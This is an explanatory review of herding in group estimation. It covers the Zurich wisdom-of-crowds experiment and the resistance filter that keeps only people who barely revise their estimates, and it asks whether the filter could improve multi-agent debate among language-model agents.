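# Can herding among deliberating AI agents be corrected by leaving out the agents that follow their peers most?

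## What is herding, and why can it spoil a group's answer?

Herding happens when members of a group converge on an answer because they see each other's answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. Most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments on people. It could also happen in groups of AI agents (here, programs built on large language models such as ChatGPT), because developers now often let several agents read each other's answers before combining them into one. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed this practice in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found 14 studies from 2023 and 70 from 2025, though their search ended in July 2025.

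Herding matters because people ordinarily treat agreement as evidence. If twelve people each work out a number alone and get similar answers, an outsider has some reason to trust those answers. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they reached it by looking at one another's answers.

### Why averaging works at all

People who estimate separately make partly different mistakes, and averaging their estimates cancels some of them. The classic example is a competition to guess the weight of an ox, which Francis Galton described in 1907. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean guess matched the outcome exactly. Galton had preferred the median guess, which Wallis quotes him as giving as 1,207 lb, 0.8 per cent above the true weight of 1,198 lb.

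A short piece of algebra shows how much averaging gains. Take any one person's error, the distance from the estimate to the truth. It has two parts: the distance from the estimate to the group's mean, and the distance from the mean to the truth. Square the sum of the two parts and average over everyone, and the cross term vanishes, because distances from a mean add up to zero. Rearranged, the result is

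collective squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

where the collective error is the error of the mean, and diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean (in other words, their variance). Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls this the diversity prediction theorem.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 70, 100 and 160. Their mean is 110, so the collective squared error is 10², or 100. Their individual squared errors are 900, 0 and 3,600, which average 1,500. The squared distances of their answers from the mean are 1,600, 100 and 2,500, which average 1,400. The difference between the two averages is 100, which equals the collective squared error.

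If the three people now see their mean and each moves halfway towards it, their estimates become 90, 105 and 135. Two of the three are closer to the truth, and the average individual error has dropped from 1,500 to 450. But diversity has also dropped, from 1,400 to 350, so the group's answer is still 110 and the collective squared error is still 100. After a second round, the estimates are 100, 107.5 and 122.5. The truth, which was originally the middle estimate, is now the lowest, and a third round would leave it outside their range.

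Adding diversity does not necessarily reduce the collective error. According to *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, the identity always holds but puts no limit on how individual error changes when diversity does. If the third person had said 190 instead of 160, diversity would have risen from 1,400 to 2,600, but the average individual error would have doubled, so the collective squared error would have risen from 100 to 400.

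### Why skewed estimates need a log scale

People's estimates of unfamiliar quantities are rarely spread evenly around a centre, because most people guess low and a few guess extremely high. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich for the population density of Switzerland, which is 184 people per square kilometre. The median of their initial estimates was 130, and the arithmetic mean was 2,644.

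This happens because people's estimates are wrong more by factors than by fixed amounts. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude may guess ten times too low or ten times too high, and on an ordinary scale the second error is much larger than the first. Taking logarithms makes the two errors equal in size. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) gives a psychological reason for using logarithms, which is that people represent numbers internally on something like a log scale. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers divide each estimate by the true value and take the logarithm, which gives the error in orders of magnitude and makes errors on different questions comparable.

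Averaging on the log scale means taking the logarithm of every estimate, averaging the logarithms, and converting the result back. This gives the geometric mean. For 10, 100 and 1,000 it is 100, while the arithmetic mean is 370. The geometric mean also estimates the median, because the logarithms of such estimates often form a roughly symmetric bell curve (statisticians then call the estimates log-normal), and in a symmetric distribution the mean and the median coincide. Taking logarithms keeps the estimates in the same order, so the middle estimate stays in the middle, and converting the mean of the logarithms back gives the median of the original numbers. The arithmetic mean is higher by a factor of exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed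 the Zurich data and put σ at 1.39 on average for the groups that saw a mean, which makes the factor about 2.6.

The bell curve is an approximation. Jayles and colleagues cite evidence that the logarithms often follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Like the bell curve, it is symmetric, so the argument about the median still holds.

In the Zurich data, whether the crowd is wise depends on the scale used to average its estimates. Lorenz and colleagues compared the group's average with each person's initial estimate. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth in only 21.3 per cent of cases, while the average on the log scale was closer in 77.1 per cent. The initial estimates for all six questions were as follows.

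| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland (per km²) | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
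| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The geometric mean is much closer to the truth than the arithmetic mean on five of the six questions and slightly closer on the other, but it is 12 to 55 per cent too low on all six. This is a shared bias, meaning that group members err in the same direction. Averaging on any scale cannot remove it, nor can asking more people of the same kind.

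### What happened when the students saw each other's estimates

The Zurich experiment is the standard demonstration of herding in estimation. The 144 students took part in 12 sessions of 12, each at a computer in a closed cubicle and unable to talk to the others. They answered each of six questions five times in a row. In each session, the students got no information between rounds for two of the questions, which served as the control. For another two, they saw the arithmetic mean of the group's previous estimates. For the remaining two, they saw all twelve estimates, as numbers and as lines on a chart. The experimenters rotated questions and conditions across sessions so that four groups answered each question under each condition.

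The experimenters paid only for accuracy. In each of the five rounds, an estimate within 10 per cent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, one within 20 per cent earned 0.70, and one within 40 per cent earned 0.35. Students earned nothing extra for agreeing with the others or misleading them. The experimenters discarded four "fun moves", absurdly high guesses that a few students made for amusement and that pushed up the mean or made steep lines on the chart. So if the students converged, they did so because they thought it would bring them closer to the truth, or because they habitually deferred to others despite the payment for accuracy.

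They did converge. Diversity, measured on the log scale, fell sharply in both conditions with information and hardly at all in the control, but the collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues call this the social influence effect.

They also measured how close the truth lay to the middle of the group's estimates. They sorted the twelve estimates and counted how far in from both ends one could go and still enclose the true value. The count is 6 when the truth lies between the sixth and seventh estimates and 0 when it lies outside all of them. Seeing others' estimates lowered the count by about one, so an observer had to include about one more person at each end to capture the truth. The drop was larger when students saw only the mean.

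The students also rated their certainty on a six-point scale after the first and fifth estimates. Those who had seen other people's estimates gained confidence relative to the control group, although their collective answer was no better.

These results don't show that influence made the group's answer worse. The collective error stayed about the same, and fell slightly when students saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues attribute that small improvement to a coincidence of their set-up. Most students had guessed too low and the arithmetic mean they saw was usually much too high, so moving towards it brought their guesses closer to the truth. With different questions, moving towards the mean could have made their guesses worse.

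The psychologist Simon Farrell objected in a published letter that the students had benefited individually, since their estimates improved and they earned more. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) accepted the point and said that it follows from the identity. If collective error is constant and diversity falls, average individual error must fall by the same amount. They were worried about an outsider who sees several confident experts with somewhat different views and wrongly assumes that the truth lies somewhere in between.

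Both sides seem right here, and the exchange narrows what "spoiling" can mean. Herding in Zurich did almost no harm to a person who only wants one number and averages all the answers. But the group could no longer use the spread of its answers as a warning, and it lost any chance that further discussion would expose the bias that nearly everyone shared. The result also doesn't hold for every group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments, including the Zurich one, and found that influence helps some groups and harms others, depending partly on how skewed the initial estimates are.

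The shared bias makes the Zurich data interesting for finding a remedy. If some students knew more than the rest and therefore changed their estimates less after seeing the others', that resistance would identify them without anyone having to know the true answer. Madirolas and de Polavieja used this idea to build a rule, the resistance filter, which combines only the initial answers of people who barely changed their estimates.

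### How AI agents deliberate

Deliberation among AI agents has much the same shape as the Zurich experiment, with the difference that agents usually exchange reasons along with their answers. A basic version runs like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone. This is its initial answer.
2. A program passes each agent the answers of the others, usually with their reasoning.
3. Each agent answers again, which gives its revised answer. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat for several rounds.
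4. The program combines the last round's answers by majority vote, mean or median.

The agents may be copies of one model (a clone group) or different models (a mixed group). Clones give different initial answers only because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formally defines the clone version, with N agents, T rounds and a majority vote over the answers of round T. When T is 1, no agent sees another's answer, so the procedure is a plain vote among separate answers and a natural baseline for measuring what later rounds add.

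*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on debate among AI agents, includes an example of an agent changing its mind. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent muddled the algebra and answered 225 gems, while the other correctly answered 595. After reading the second solution, the first agent fixed the number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong and arrived at 560. A round later it said it agreed with its peer and gave 595. The agents converged on the right answer, so this doesn't count as herding. But the first agent took the last step by agreeing with its peer, and an agent that agrees this readily could just as easily adopt a peer's mistake. Du and colleagues described their agents as "agreeable" and suspected that training on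 human feedback was the cause.

Other designs change some of these steps. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models forecast real events. Each model saw all three forecasts with the reasoning behind them and could revise its own once, and the group's answer was the median. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three agents tried to agree in a simulated chat room, writing messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. Each agent was then asked privately for a revised answer. One task was to estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar, scored by squared error on a log scale, as in Zurich. In another version, the agents saw only each other's numbers, which is closest to the students' situation. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026; a different Lorenz) borrows the Delphi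 method from human expert panels. A mediator, itself an AI agent, summarises the estimates and arguments without attributing them to anyone. The panel's answer is the mean for single values and the median where the distribution is skewed.

Voting is the most common choice for step 4. Among the 97 designs in their survey with a stated rule for reaching the final answer, Motger and colleagues counted majority votes in 46.4 per cent, unanimous consensus in 20.6 per cent and numerical averages in 4.1 per cent. A vote or an average over the last round uses answers that the agents have already adjusted to each other. However, the program's records still contain the initial answers and the distance each agent moved, which is all the resistance filter needs. No published study appears to have run the filter on AI agents.

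When AI agents herd, does the group's answer become more accurate if we leave out the agents that followed their peers most and combine only the initial answers of those that resisted? If so, is the gain larger than the gain from simpler rules, such as combining every agent's initial answer?

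## How does the method of keeping only people who resist influence work?

The resistance filter requires two estimates from each person, one made alone and one made after seeing the group's estimates. It keeps only the people whose estimates moved least towards the group's. It doesn't require a record of how well people did on earlier questions.

Madirolas and de Polavieja used a rule for how people revise an estimate to infer, from the Zurich data, how much each student had followed the group.

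### How people revise an estimate

Suppose a student first puts the length of the Swiss–Italian border at 100 km and then learns that the group's value is 400 km. Most models of social influence have the student cover some share of the 300 km in between. Madirolas and de Polavieja have the student cover a share of the distance on the log scale instead, because that is the scale on which estimates like these form a bell curve. Their rule is

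log x₂ = (1 − w) log x₁ + w log s

or, without the logarithms,

x₂ = x₁^(1−w) × s^w

where x₁ is the initial estimate, x₂ the revised one and s the group's value. The social weight, w, is the share of the distance that the student moves. The revised estimate is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the student's own number and the group's. If w is 0.5, the student goes to 200 km, because it takes a factor of 4 to get from 100 to 400 and a factor of 2 is half of that on a log scale. An ordinary average would give 250.

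For students who saw only the group's arithmetic mean, s is that mean. For those who saw all twelve estimates, Madirolas and de Polavieja set s to the geometric mean of the twelve, which no student saw.

The rule predicts that students who saw the full list would move closer together around the same centre as before, since the geometric mean is already the centre of their estimates on the log scale. Students who saw the arithmetic mean would also move closer together, but they would drift upwards because that mean was usually far too high. Both predictions held. The distribution of estimates in the control groups barely changed, so a second attempt alone can't explain the convergence.

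Madirolas and de Polavieja calculated the social weight from how much the students' estimates converged. In the groups that saw the full list, the standard deviation of the log estimates fell to a little under 70 per cent of its earlier value, which in their model corresponds to a social weight of 0.53. With that weight, the student in the example would revise an estimate of 100 km to about 208 km.

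This is more than people usually move. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets in which people revised an estimate after getting advice. On average, people moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues count the average of several people's estimates as high-quality advice, so the Zurich students were close to the usual figure for such advice. The format of the information may matter too. Jayles and colleagues compared full and averaged information in 2021 and found that people follow an average substantially more than a list of separate estimates. In Zurich, though, the spread of estimates shrank about equally with either format.

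### The average hides people who never moved

A single weight of 0.53 can't fully describe how the students responded. If every student who saw the full list had moved 53 per cent of the way to the centre, the standard deviation would have fallen to 47 per cent of its earlier size, but it fell only to almost 70 per cent. Suppose instead that 53 per cent of the students adopted the group's value and the rest did not move. The average squared distance from the centre would then fall to 47 per cent, and its square root, the standard deviation, would fall to 69 per cent. The observed spread is what we would expect if some students kept their own estimates and others adopted the group's.

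To see whether individuals really differ like this, Madirolas and de Polavieja solved the revision rule for the weight:

w = (y₂ − y₁) / (m − y₁)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the logarithms of a person's initial and revised estimates, and m is the logarithm of the group's value. For the student who starts at 100 km and sees 400, repeating 100 gives a weight of 0, answering 200 gives 0.5, and answering 400 gives 1. The weight is above 1 if the student overshoots the group (answering 800 gives 1.5) and below 0 if the student moves away from it (answering 50 gives −0.5).

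The weights in the Zurich data peaked at 0 and 1. Other students had weights in between, and some overshot the group or moved away from it. About half of the students resisted influence.

Psychologists have long used the same fraction, usually without logarithms, and call it the "weight of advice". *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives its typical mean as 0.3 but explains that the mean can mislead, because someone who ignores advice 70 per cent of the time and adopts it completely the rest of the time also averages 0.3 without ever compromising. The paper cites work by Soll and Larrick, who plotted the individual weights and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. *The Wisdom of the Network* (2018), a study of people who could see their neighbours' guesses, defines resistance as one minus the weight of advice. This measure ignores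 direction, so a person who moves away from the group scores the same as one who moves an equal distance towards it.

A larger experiment confirms the peaks. In *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied the log formula to 5,394 pairs of estimates from France and found sharp peaks at exactly 0 and 1, with a median weight of 0.34. The weights ranged from −30 to 200. Such extreme values can arise when someone's initial estimate is very close to the group's, because the denominator of the fraction is then close to zero and even a small change of mind produces a very large weight.

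### Dropping the followers

On the border question, the geometric mean of all the students' initial estimates was 302 km, while the true length is 734 km. Once every student had a social weight, Madirolas and de Polavieja removed students one at a time, starting with those with the highest weights, and recalculated the geometric mean of the remaining initial estimates. At each stage, they kept only students whose weight, ignoring its sign, was at most some threshold ω. This also removed students who moved a long way in the opposite direction from the group.

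The geometric mean rose to close to 800 km for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.1. It dropped again at the lowest thresholds, where few students remained.

A small subgroup's geometric mean can be far from the crowd's by chance, so Madirolas and de Polavieja tested each threshold. For a threshold that left n students, they drew n initial estimates at random from the whole crowd, took the geometric mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random subgroups whose geometric mean was at least as far from the crowd's as the resisters' was. On the border question, the thresholds that were significant at the 0.05 level lay between 0.06 and 0.45, and their subgroups had geometric means from 816 down to 464 km.

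That is a wide range, and someone using the filter needs one number. The main version of the method averages over all the thresholds that passed and gives more say to those with lower p-values:

filtered estimate = Σ q(ω) G(ω) / Σ q(ω), with q(ω) = 0.05 − p(ω)

G(ω) is the geometric mean of the subgroup at threshold ω. The formula here uses a sum where the paper uses an integral. A threshold with a p-value of 0.001 has almost five times the weight of one with a p-value of 0.04. Thresholds with p-values above 0.05 have zero weight. Thresholds above 0.5 also have zero weight, because people who moved more than halfway hardly resisted influence. For the border, this gives an estimate of 714 km, which is 2.7 per cent too low.

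Madirolas and de Polavieja also tried counting all the significant thresholds equally, which gives 689 km, and using only the most significant one, 0.25, which gives 780 km. All three answers are within 7 per cent of the truth, whereas the crowd's answer was 59 per cent too low.

The test can only show that the resisters' estimates differ from the crowd's. If they are much the same, no threshold passes the test and the filter produces no answer. To conclude that the resisters are closer to the truth, Laan, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2017) assume in *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* that people with more accurate information should feel less uncertain, and that people who feel less uncertain should be harder to move.

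### Looking for clusters instead

The threshold method treats everyone below a given weight as one group. This can fail if the resisters disagree with each other, so Madirolas and de Polavieja added a second method for those cases.

They plotted each student as a point, with the social weight on one axis and the log of the initial estimate on the other, and smoothed the points into a surface that was higher where more students lay close together. They kept only the students in the densest region, where the surface was at least half its maximum height. They then fitted two bell-shaped clusters (a Gaussian mixture) to these students and found the centre of the cluster with the lower social weights.

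The result depends somewhat on the amount of smoothing, so they repeated the procedure at four resolutions. On the border question, the resisters' cluster was centred between 422 and 512 km, which is better than the crowd's 302 km but much worse than the threshold method's 714 km. The cluster of students with high weights did worse than the crowd, with errors of about 70 per cent.

### Initial estimates and geometric means

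The filter takes the geometric mean of the resisters' initial answers, not the median of their final ones.

The confusion about the median comes from an earlier short version of the work. *Wisdom of the Confident* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2014) refers to the "median of this subgroup" in its introduction, but the calculation uses the geometric mean of first estimates. The two are usually close for estimates like these, but they can differ noticeably in a small subgroup. For example, if three resisters estimate 200, 300 and 900 km, the median is 300 km and the geometric mean is about 378 km.

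Using the initial estimates matters more. A student whose weight is exactly 0 has the same initial and revised estimates, but the filter also keeps students who moved part of the way. Suppose a student starts at 800 km, sees a group value of 300 km and has a weight of 0.4. The revised estimate is about 540 km, which contains a good part of the group's error. The filter uses this revised estimate only to decide whether to keep the student, and then uses the initial 800 km as the student's answer.

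With AI agents, too, averaging the last-round answers of those that moved least would be a different rule.

### What the filter found in the Zurich data

The threshold method and clustering each found a distinct subgroup of resisters on three of the six questions. Between them, the two methods found subgroups on four questions.

| Question | True value | Whole crowd | Filter, main version | Filter, all three versions | Clustering, four resolutions |
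|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 (−59%) | 714 (−3%) | 689 to 780 | 422 to 512 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 257 (−60%) | 624 (−2%) | 624 | no clear clusters |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 (−60%) | 6,170 (−33%) | 5,984 to 7,037 | 3,881 to 7,699 |
| Population density of Switzerland (per km²) | 184 | 115 (−38%) | no subgroup | no subgroup | 171 to 177 |
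| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | not reported | no subgroup | no subgroup | no clear clusters |
| Inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006 | 10,067 | not reported | no subgroup | no subgroup | no clear clusters |

On rapes, only one subgroup passed the significance test, which is why all three versions give 624.

The paper's text and table disagree on the assaults question. The text gives 6,654, 6,313 and 7,557 for the three versions, while the table gives 6,170, 5,984 and 7,037. The figures above come from the table. With either set, the filter's answer is closer to the truth than the crowd's but still well short of it. Clustering gave 7,699 at three of the four resolutions. At the finest one, the students split into at least four small peaks and the answer fell to 3,881, hardly better than the crowd's.

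The population density estimates show why the second method, clustering, is useful. Many resisters gave estimates close to the truth, but a few gave very low ones that pulled the geometric mean back towards the crowd's. Clustering separated the main peak from these low ones, and its result was within about 7 per cent of the truth at every resolution.

The crowd's values here are lower than the geometric means for all 144 students, probably because students in the control condition saw no group value and so have no social weight. The choice of crowd makes a big difference on assaults. Without any filter, the geometric mean of all 144 initial estimates was 6,039, nearly as close to the truth as the filter's 6,170.

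The full set of students had done best on the two questions where neither method found a subgroup, murders and Zurich's growth. Their geometric means were 12 and 19 per cent too low, so there was less error to correct and finding no subgroup did little harm.

Later researchers also tested a softer version of the method, which keeps everyone but gives more weight to people who resist influence. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had a minute to agree on an answer, after which each person could privately revise their own estimate. The agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the initial estimates, including one that gave people more weight the less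 they later changed their estimates.

This tests the filter only indirectly, because the rule dropped nobody and measured how far people moved in raw numbers. It ignored how far they were from the group to begin with, so it treated someone who already agreed with the group as a strong resister. But the result suggests that discussion can produce something that no reweighting of the initial estimates recovers. In a follow-up with 100 students, Navajas and colleagues asked how the groups had reached agreement. The students gave the highest ratings to sharing arguments and reasoning together, and the lowest to following whoever was least willing to change their mind. The Zurich students had seen only numbers and had no arguments to share.

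### Who the resisters were

The threshold method classed about 25 per cent of people as resisters on average, give or take 13 percentage points, and clustering classed about 10 per cent. At most 96 students saw other people's estimates on any one question, so the filtered answer typically rests on about two dozen people or fewer with the threshold method and ten or fewer with clustering.

The people who resisted influence were mostly different from question to question. Madirolas and de Polavieja compared the resisters on the four questions where they had found some, and only the border and rape questions shared significantly more of them than chance would produce. This suggests that resistance depends more on what someone knows about a particular question than on a stubborn character. But each student saw others' estimates on only four questions, which isn't much data for detecting a stable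 trait. Jayles and colleagues asked 29 questions and did find a stable trait. They used the first 24 to pick out the quarter of people whose weights were closest to 0 and the quarter whose weights were closest to 1. On the last five questions, the people with weights closest to 0 kept their own estimates about seven times as often as they adopted the group's, while those with weights closest to 1 did so less than twice as often.

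Madirolas and de Polavieja found that the Zurich students' stated confidence was a poor guide to how strongly they resisted influence. The relationship was statistically significant, but confidence accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in social weight (R² = 0.03). Most students reported low confidence, including most of those who then did not change their estimates. Madirolas and de Polavieja also tried filtering by confidence instead of resistance, keeping only students above a given confidence level. No level produced an estimate significantly different from the crowd's on any of the six questions.

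In the French experiment, again by contrast, Jayles and colleagues found that more confident people followed the group less and were more accurate, especially before they saw anyone else's estimate. The people who kept their estimates had been the most accurate to begin with, and those who adopted the group's value or overshot it had been among the least accurate. Resisters therefore tended to know more in both experiments, as the filter requires, but the results differ on whether resisters are aware of it.

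### Why resisters might be closer to the truth

The students seemed to fall into subgroups centred on different values. Madirolas and de Polavieja also tried a model in which everyone works out the answer in the same way but some people are less careful, so each person aims at the true value with a different amount of random error. This model predicted the data very poorly.

They suggest that the subgroups used different methods, each with its own bias. On the border question, a student in a hurry might picture a straight line between the two ends of the border, which measures 288 km on a map. That fits the estimates of the students with high social weights, which centred on 216 km, give or take 157. Others might have recalled the border's winding shape or half-remembered the actual figure, and so estimated a greater length. The low-weight cluster centred on 512 km, give or take 269.

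This would also explain why the two groups reacted differently to the same information. Someone who pictures the winding shape ignores 300 km as impossible, while someone who drew a straight line knows it was a crude shortcut and readily accepts a higher number. Neither is sure of the exact length, so both report low confidence. Madirolas and de Polavieja add that differences in expertise may also contribute. A student might know slightly more than the others, too little to claim any confidence but enough to keep their estimate when the others disagree.

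This account is plausible, but it is inferred from the students' estimates, not from anything they said about their reasoning. The resisters could also have been more accurate without knowing more than the others. According to *Crowd control* (2021), people in estimation experiments give more weight to the group's value when it is higher than their own than when it is lower, though this may depend partly on the kind of question. People with low estimates would then revise them more readily than people with high estimates. Because the Zurich crowd guessed too low on every question, this tendency alone could mean that the resisters' initial estimates were higher than the others', and therefore more accurate.

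## How strong is the evidence that the method works for people?

The evidence that the resistance filter works for people comes from a single reanalysis. Madirolas and de Polavieja developed the method on the Zurich data and measured its gains on the same data. The filter improved the estimate on four of the six questions, sometimes by a great deal, but luck or some peculiarity of these questions could have produced much of that gain.

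### All four crowds guessed too low

On the four questions where the method helped, the crowd's estimate was 38 to 60 per cent too low, so any rule that raised it by a reasonable amount would also have helped. On the border question, the crowd's estimate was 302 km and the true answer was 734 km, so any answer between 302 km and 1,166 km would have been closer.

Take a rule that ignores resistance and simply doubles the crowd's estimate:

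| Question | Crowd's error | Error after doubling | Error of the threshold method, main version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | −59% | −18% | −3% |
| Rapes | −60% | −20% | −2% |
| Assaults | −60% | −21% | −33% |
| Population density | −38% | +25% | no subgroup |

Doubling improves all four estimates and beats the threshold method on assaults. But nobody would choose a factor of two without knowing the answers, and doubling would have made estimates much worse elsewhere. For murders, it would have moved the geometric mean from 12 per cent too low to 76 per cent too high. The threshold method did not change that estimate. It found resisters on exactly the three questions where the full set of students was furthest from the truth. Three questions picked at random would match those three only one time in 20. This match is probably the best evidence in the data that the resisters knew something.

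The direction of the shifts is weaker evidence. If the resisters had differed from the crowd in random directions, all four estimates would have risen one time in 16. That figure holds only if the questions are independent, and they may not be, because the same students answered all of them.

People follow the group more readily when its value is higher than their own, so the resisters may have given higher estimates even if they knew no more than the followers. Jayles and colleagues also found this tendency in their 2021 experiment with 216 people and 42 questions, in which people who started below the group's value were much less accurate than people who started above it. On questions where most people guess too high, the same tendency would make the resisters less accurate than the followers.

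*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) simulates people who drift towards the group's arithmetic mean but are also pulled back towards their own initial estimates. Whether influence helped depended on the direction of the group's initial error. When the group started about 59 per cent too low, influence improved its answer at nearly every setting, and a stronger pull towards initial estimates made the result worse. When the group started about 15 per cent too high, influence made its answer less accurate, and a stronger pull towards initial estimates helped. These results concern revised estimates, which the filter doesn't use, but they show why six questions with the same direction of error are a poor basis for a general claim about resistance.

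### What the significance tests and the seven versions can answer

A low p-value indicates that the resisters' estimates differed from the crowd's, not that they were more accurate, because the calculation doesn't use the true value. The advantage is that nobody tuned the threshold to hit the right answer. But the evidence on accuracy then comes from only three questions for the threshold method and three for clustering, with two questions common to both.

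The published procedure also chooses thresholds by their p-values without correcting for the number of subgroups it tests. It tries many overlapping subgroups on each question and keeps those that differ significantly from the crowd. Even if social weights were unrelated to estimates, the chance that at least one subgroup would pass at the 0.05 level would be well above 5 per cent. The border result would probably still be significant after a correction, because its best threshold has a p-value of 0.0002. The result on rapes is less certain, because only one subgroup passed.

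A subgroup that passes by luck must have a mean far from the crowd's. When the crowd's mean is 60 per cent too low, a subgroup mean that is higher by chance looks like a large gain in accuracy.

The method's seven versions, three based on thresholds and four on clustering, broadly agree, which suggests that the gains don't depend much on how the method separates resisters from everyone else. But all seven use the same students, the same estimates and the same formula for the social weight, so a chance pattern in the data would affect them all. Using clustering when the threshold method finds no resisters also gives the filter a second chance to find some on each question. A stricter test would fix one version in advance and apply it to new questions.

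### People who start close to the group's value

The formula for the social weight is unreliable for people who start very close to the group's value, because even a small change of mind then gives them an enormous weight. Suppose the group's value is 300 km and the filter keeps people whose weight is at most 0.25, ignoring the sign:

| Initial estimate (km) | Revised estimate (km) | Social weight | Does the filter keep this person? |
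|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 115 | 0.13 | yes |
| 295 | 310 | 2.95 | no |
| 295 | 290 | −1.02 | no |
| 299 | 310 | 10.8 | no |
| 300 | 310 | undefined | no |

The first two people both moved by 15 km, yet the filter keeps one and drops the other as an extreme follower. In their 2021 experiment, Jayles and colleagues discarded weights below −1.05 or above 2.05 for this reason, which removed 4.3 per cent of the answers. Another 0.5 per cent had no defined weight. At that rate, the problem would affect only four or five of the 96 students who saw other people's estimates on each Zurich question. The problem matters most at strict thresholds, where few people remain. The people the filter wrongly drops are close to the crowd's estimate, so dropping them makes the remaining subgroup look more different from the crowd than it should.

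People who start close to the group's value also have less reason to move. In both experiments by Jayles and colleagues, and in *Crowd control*, people on average gave the group's value more weight the further it was from their own estimate. However, *Crowd control* cites two studies in which people gave less weight to advice that was very far from their own estimates.

This can make resisters more accurate without making the filter useful. Suppose the truth is 200 and five people guess 10, 90, 100, 110 and 1,000. The three in the middle see a group value of about 100 and keep their estimates, while the other two move. The resisters were wrong by a factor of only about two, and the others by factors of 20 and five. But the resisters' geometric mean is about 100, the same as the whole crowd's. The filter can help only if the resisters' estimates are also centred on a different value from the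 crowd's.

### Do accurate people move less in other experiments?

One way to avoid the problem of closeness is to compare people who are equally far from their peers. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, did this with people recruited online and placed in networks of 40. In 13 decentralised networks, everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours. In 13 centralised ones, a single person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. People in eight control groups of the same size saw no one else's answers. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar and the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. They answered each question three times and earned more for accurate answers.

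Becker and colleagues defined a "revision coefficient" as the correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision, after accounting for their distance from their neighbours' average. A positive coefficient means that, of two people equally far from that average, the less accurate one tends to move more. The coefficient was 0.25 over the whole experiment, 0.13 for the first revision and 0.37 for the second. The filter measures how people respond when they first see the group's estimates, so 0.13 is the first figure to compare with it. At that value, initial error explains less than 2 per cent (0.13 squared) of the variation in revision size that distance leaves unexplained.

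Even a weak link between accuracy and resistance to peers can improve a group's answer without leaving anyone out. Suppose the truth is 100. One person answers 100 and doesn't move, while another answers 40 and then moves halfway to the group mean of 70. The mean rises to 77.5. In the decentralised networks, the average error of the group mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks. In the control groups, the error barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68.

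In the centralised networks, the group's result depended on one person. When that person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) reaches a matching conclusion mathematically for networks where everyone is equally central: influence helps if the more accurate people are less susceptible to it and harms if they are more susceptible.

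These gains came from ordinary averages of revised answers, so for people the filter has to do better than a process that already gives accurate members somewhat more influence. Becker and colleagues also found that accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations of 0.04 for counts and prices and 0.03 for percentages. This supports the filter's design, since identifying resisters afresh on each question makes more sense than keeping a permanent list of good estimators.

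A similar link appears in data on four questions from a later experiment with 609 people. In *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, Mahjabin and Baten (2025) found correlations of −0.12 to −0.19 between people's initial error and the weight they gave to their own estimate, so more accurate people again held on to their estimates a little more. These correlations don't adjust for how far people's estimates were from those of their peers.

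### Which followers were inaccurate?

In the 2017 French experiment, Jayles and colleagues sorted answers into five types by social weight. They also secretly added "virtual experts" who always gave the true value. These experts made up 0, 20, 43 or 80 per cent of the sequence of contributors, and each person saw the geometric mean of the last one or three answers.

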